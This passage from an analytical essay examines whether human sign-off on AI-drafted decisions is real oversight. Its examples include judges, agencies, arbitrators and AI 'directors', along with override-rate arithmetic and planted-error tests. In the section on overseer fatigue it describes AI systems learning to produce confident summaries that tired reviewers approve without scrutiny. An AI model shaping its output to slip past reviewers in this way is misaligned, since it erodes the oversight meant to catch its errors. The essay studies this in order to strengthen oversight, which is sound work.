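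Cigna replied that the software only matched codes and used no AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they kept no one from getting care. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some claims but let others continue, including the claim that such denials violated health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. ProPublica's figures do not show how many denials were wrong, and a crude list of codes may still be right most of the time.

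A heavy workload can make human sign-off meaningless even when no software is making recommendations. After the American housing crash, lenders who wanted to seize homes through the courts had to file sworn statements from employees with personal knowledge of the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, roughly one for every minute at his desk. In 2010 a volunteer lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine questioned him under oath, and he admitted that he did not check most of what he swore to. Other large lenders had used similar "robo-signers". In 2012 the five biggest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

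The Los Angeles court in the law students' trial has a milder version of the same problem. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt file, checking more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have ended the case, but the court had refused none of the 92. The review was weak before any AI was involved. An AI assistant that finds the relevant page could give the attorneys more influence than they have now, if the court lets them keep the time it saves. Some of its judges are already considering a stricter approach to hearsay evidence, which would require more of the attorneys' time.

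### Two agencies with the same override rate

Override rates are easy to collect, because the software logs every change, but hard to interpret. At a hypothetical agency, an AI system drafts decisions on 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer overrides ten drafts and is right about eight, so she catches only 16% of the errors even though 80% of her overrides are correct. A second agency has a better system, which gets only ten files wrong. Its reviewer also overrides ten drafts and is right about eight, but catches 80% of the errors.

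| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors in 1,000 files | 50 | 10 |
| Drafts overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides that fixed an error | 8 | 8 |
| Share of errors caught | 16% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 44 | 4 |

The last row counts the errors each reviewer missed plus the two good drafts she spoiled. Both agencies would report an override rate of 1%. In general, if the machine gets a share *e* of files wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the good drafts, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. An agency that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. If an expert rechecks the overrides, the agency learns how many were right, but not how many errors the reviewer missed.

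The agency can find the missing number by planting errors. Suppose the first agency adds 100 drafts with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue without telling her which they are, and she catches 16. Her catch rate is then about 16%, though with a sample that size the true figure probably lies between 10% and 24%. If the eight real errors she fixed were also about 16% of the total, the machine made about 50. Airport security has used this method for years, with software that inserts an image of a gun or a knife into the X-ray of an ordinary bag.

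Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such tests, which they call "canaries", for people who supervise AI agents. They also suggest watching for override rates that fall as the work gets harder, and warn that an employer could use the same data to police its staff. The planted mistakes must resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot a misspelt name may still not notice that a draft misreads a medical report. Somebody must also remove any planted drafts she approves before the agency sends them out.

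Deciding how often to plant errors is harder. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. So a reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, because she rarely sees any. An agency that plants many errors would keep her alert but overestimate how well she does on ordinary days.

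Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused some scores to be miscalculated, which accidentally created something like an experiment with planted errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores, and reported in 2020 that staff had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The staff could not see the correct score, so they must have noticed that the one they were given did not fit what they had heard from the caller or read in the family's records.

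This is some of the best evidence that a required reviewer can change outcomes for the better. The staff had their own information, and because the tool was new, they had learned to assess such calls without it. The study does not show whether people who have always worked with a score would notice the same faults.

### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think that such people might not. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work they build on, observed in 1983 that automation leaves human operators with the rare and difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse by asking for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train a system on tired reviewers' approvals, it can learn to produce confident summaries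 that are easy to approve, and these make the next reviewer less careful.

The paper reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites is users' own accounts. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from medicine. They measured the performance of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed. Still, a drop of that size among experienced doctors within months is a reason to doubt that an official who catches errors now will keep catching them.

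One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often as part of a long plan she has not followed. The judges in Virginia relied less on their scores over time, which is some evidence for the objection. But they were still hearing cases and passing sentences themselves, which gave them the practice that Bainbridge's operators had lost.

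To preserve that practice, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that they record their own view before they see the AI's output. The second proposal resembles the standard of evidence that Colorado considered and dropped. It would show when an official deferred to the AI on a discretionary decision. Planted errors can't show this, because such decisions have no single right answer.

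## Judges, officials and directors in practice

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated to the original day, that still cited a case that does not exist. He later explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, which reached the docket without his chambers' usual review because of "a lapse in human oversight".

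The order had legal force because it carried Wingate's name. He may well have reached the same result without the software, since he later issued a second injunction that blocked the law for longer. The software may therefore have changed only his stated reasons. In October 2026 an appeals court lifted the second injunction and moved the case to another judge, but it imposed no sanction.

The state's lawyers could catch these errors because they were blatant. In New Jersey another federal judge, Julien Neals, withdrew an opinion in July 2025 after a lawyer flagged invented quotations, and he later said an intern had used ChatGPT. Schlegel, in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, warns that courts will lose legitimacy if people believe machines write their opinions. But if a machine's draft is fluent and its citations are real, the losing side has nothing to flag. As models make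 fewer blatant mistakes, there will be fewer scandals, even if judges read the models' drafts less carefully.

Nobody knows how many rulings begin as AI drafts. Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, about six in ten used at least one AI tool in their work, most often for legal research. The rise of AI-written opinions is now visible enough to be the subject of *Against AI-Shaming v2*, by the American law professor Lessig (2026).

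Courts have started to specify which parts of a judge's work AI may do. India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on 3 June 2026 under which AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" (quoted in rawveg 2026, *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*). They would ban AI from deciding cases, sentencing, and producing bail scores like those American judges use, but would allow it for legal research and translation. The regulations were still a draft in September, according to *Beyond the Courtroom* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog). With more than 56 million cases pending, Indian judges would have a strong incentive to rely heavily on whatever AI research the rules permit.

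Quebec's courts let judges use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence or draft reasons, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). A judge who writes first has already formed a view, which is what Mitchell and colleagues want from reviewers of AI agents. But outsiders can't see whether a judge wrote first. A New York bill would discipline judges who use AI recklessly in their decisions, as the Queens Daily Eagle reported in *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Complaints under the bill would probably still depend on somebody finding an obvious error.

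### An arbitrator's signature

In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award by an arbitrator, a private judge chosen by the parties, who had relied on cases and legal writings invented by an AI system. He had dismissed a care provider's claim that a public health authority owed it about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court held that the parties were entitled to a decision from the person they had chosen, and that he had in effect delegated his authority. The court added that AI assistance alone does not void an award. If the sources had been genuine, the award might well have survived this challenge, even if the AI system had determined the outcome.

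The American Arbitration Association (AAA) openly offers a similar division of labour. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The system summarises the documents, the parties correct the summary, and the system drafts an award. A human arbitrator can revise the draft and must approve it before it binds anyone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA puts the cost saving at 35 to 45%. With no hearing to cut, much of that presumably comes from paying the arbitrator for fewer hours. She can reject a draft, but the service is cheap only if she does so rarely and quickly.

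If private tribunals became much faster and cheaper, litigants might leave the courts, and the courts might copy the tribunals to keep up. This hasn't happened yet. By March 2026 the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI system had issued no awards, partly because both sides must consent and a party that owes money seldom wants a quick ruling. But consent could become easier to obtain. Many American companies put arbitration clauses in their standard contracts, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. A customer might then agree to an AI-drafted award by accepting the terms of a phone contract. American courts could do little about a careless human reviewer, because they generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

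California has tried to prevent this with a law, signed by Governor Newsom on 30 September 2026, that forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) read an earlier version as excluding the AAA's system from arbitrations based in California, but noted that that version specified no penalties for arbitrators. Federal arbitration law may also override a state's outright ban.

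Courts may feel the pressure from their suppliers before competitors. The AI company Clio has hired the president of the American Arbitration Association, a former chief justice of Michigan, to run its judiciary business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin and Daniel Ho (2026) propose that the judiciary instead test leading models in a secure system under its own control.

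### Ministers and nurses

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister but left the power with a human. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that the system, called Diella, would be his minister for public procurement and would gradually take over decisions on tenders to rid them of corruption. The constitution allows only people who could sit in parliament to become ministers, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister". Rama can overrule Diella or switch it off. The state IT agency that built Diella can also influence its decisions by changing how the system assesses bids. In December 2025 a court put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected bid-rigging.

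American regulators are closer to the usual worry that officials will rubber-stamp what AI produces. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that the model could do 80 to 90% of the writing, and the department's general counsel said he wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect. Senior officials would still sign the rules, and staff experts or White House reviewers could object to a draft if they had time to find its flaws.

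Old case law limits what a challenger could prove. *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned an agriculture secretary who had set the rates livestock traders could charge. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said judges should not question the secretary about how he reached his decision. An official must therefore consider the evidence, but a challenger usually has to show from the written record that the official did not. A model can produce a very thorough record, including replies to each public comment.

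Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled people at home and used their own judgment to set each person's hours of paid care. The state then had a program set the hours from the nurses' assessments and did not let the nurses change the result. The program cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for her and others. Officials could not explain in court how the program calculated the hours, and the case revealed that the program had mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy.

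A state judge stopped the program in 2018, but only because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. With proper notice, the formula might have been lawful. The nurses could see that a patient needed more help, but they had no authority to refuse the program's figure, so lawyers had to challenge it.

### Directors on paper

Long before AI, some companies had directors who decided nothing. A nominee director lends his name to a company that somebody else runs. A British government review in 1998 estimated that the residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 people, held about 15,000 directorships. A rule that directors must be human wouldn't have excluded any of these residents.

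The Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund, a Cayman Islands hedge fund that collapsed in 2009, had two directors, the brother and stepfather of the man who managed its money. They had the legal power to refuse any transaction, but they signed the papers he sent and failed to notice that the fund's main assets were contracts with another company he controlled. A judge ordered them to pay $111 million in 2011. An appeal court reversed the order in 2015, and they paid no damages. The fund's articles protected directors from liability unless they were guilty of wilful neglect or default, and the court did not think the two had knowingly failed in their duties.

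British law partly addresses the use of nominee directors by treating anyone whose instructions a board usually follows as a "shadow director" with duties of their own. This works when a person gives the instructions, but if a board routinely follows a model, a court would have to look for whoever configured it, and that person may never have considered the decision in dispute.

Most AI "directors" have had no legal vote, but one had considerable influence without one. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. Legally, VITAL was only an observer, but the managing partner later said the board had agreed not to make any investment without its support, which gave the program a veto for as long as the directors kept to the agreement.

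International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer's seat on its board in 2024. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI board member with a vote. Kazakh company law allows only natural persons on boards, so the vote's legal force is doubtful. Even if the vote were valid, it would be one among several, so the system would have less power than VITAL had.

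### Is a human decision worth having?

A machine that decides well is harder to object to than the Arkansas program, which made bad decisions that nobody could explain. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, American law professors who discuss Arkansas at length, argued in 2021 that agencies hold power because legislators trust their expertise and discretion, so officials who hand decisions to software they don't understand undermine the justification for that power. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that even if a machine's verdicts were as good as a human judge's, defendants would lose the value of being judged by a fellow human who can take responsibility for the decision.

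Both arguments require someone who actually decides. A judge who signs an unread draft cannot answer for its reasoning, and an official who always defers to a program contributes no expertise. Anyone persuaded by Calo and Citron or by Tasioulas should object to a human who rubber-stamps a machine's decisions almost as strongly as to a robot judge.

Eric Alston and William Lehr base their case on three kinds of hard decision that existing law does not settle, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). In the first, technology creates a situation lawmakers did not foresee. In the second, everyone agrees on the facts but not on whether they meet a standard such as "reasonable care". In the third, a judge must weigh interests with no common measure, such as a free press against a fair trial. An algorithm can decide such cases only if somebody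 has already fixed the values it applies, and choosing those values is the court's job. Alston and Lehr think this remains true however capable AI becomes. Automation would move the political choice to whoever designs and governs the system.

This is a good argument about where power would go, but it justifies reserving only part of a judge's work for humans. Alston and Lehr accept AI assistance in routine matters, so someone or something has to sort the routine cases from the hard ones. If software does the sorting, judges will never see a hard case that it misclassifies as routine.

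In 2020 Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected a general right to a human decision and argued instead for a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai added in 2022 that the fair comparison is between machines and real officials, who get tired, hold prejudices and often can't explain themselves either. An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) partly supports them. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant was and hardly at all to precedent, while the model did the reverse. Posner and Saran did not conclude that the model was the better judge, since good judges sometimes have reason to depart from a precedent.

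Huq's position is most convincing where somebody can later check the decision, for instance by seeing whether a released defendant returned to court. Nobody can use outcomes like this to calibrate a system's judgment of how much a free press is worth. But most of the drafts a benefits official reviews concern checkable matters such as income and medical history. If voters came to accept Huq's view for those drafts, lawmakers would have little reason to keep paying for human reviewers, and the legitimacy objection would apply only to a small number of contested cases.

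### What people accept

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested public attitudes to AI judges in two experiments published in 2022. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. The preference for humans seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on a wish for human contact. If so, the preference could weaken as people come to think machines are more accurate.

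In an earlier experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany about decisions on the EU budget. Participants tended to see decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate. But when politicians decided together with AI, participants rated the process and its results no differently from when politicians decided alone, though they thought politicians alone gave citizens more say. This is a problem for the legitimacy objection, because the public may be satisfied with a human working with the AI, however little that human contributes.

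Surveys show no steady trend towards acceptance of AI in government. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of Britons were opposed. Dislike of politicians may explain much of the support. In British surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the share of people concerned about AI assessing eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022–23 to 59% two years later.

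Experience with AI might reverse this. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't, although people who already trusted it were also more likely to start using it. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re predicts instead that judges will use AI's rhetorical skill to promote their own legitimacy, and that the public will become more cynical to avoid being fooled.

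AI leaders at Meta and OpenAI have publicly sided with human authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should prefer once the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency.

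Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of praising human control without changing what their companies build.

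Amodei's distinction works for the car and the drug, but it is harder to apply in a government office. Drafting an entire transport regulation is a task, but to the people who must obey the regulation, it is also a large part of governing. An official could respect the distinction, keep her legal authority and still sign a rule in which every choice came from the model.
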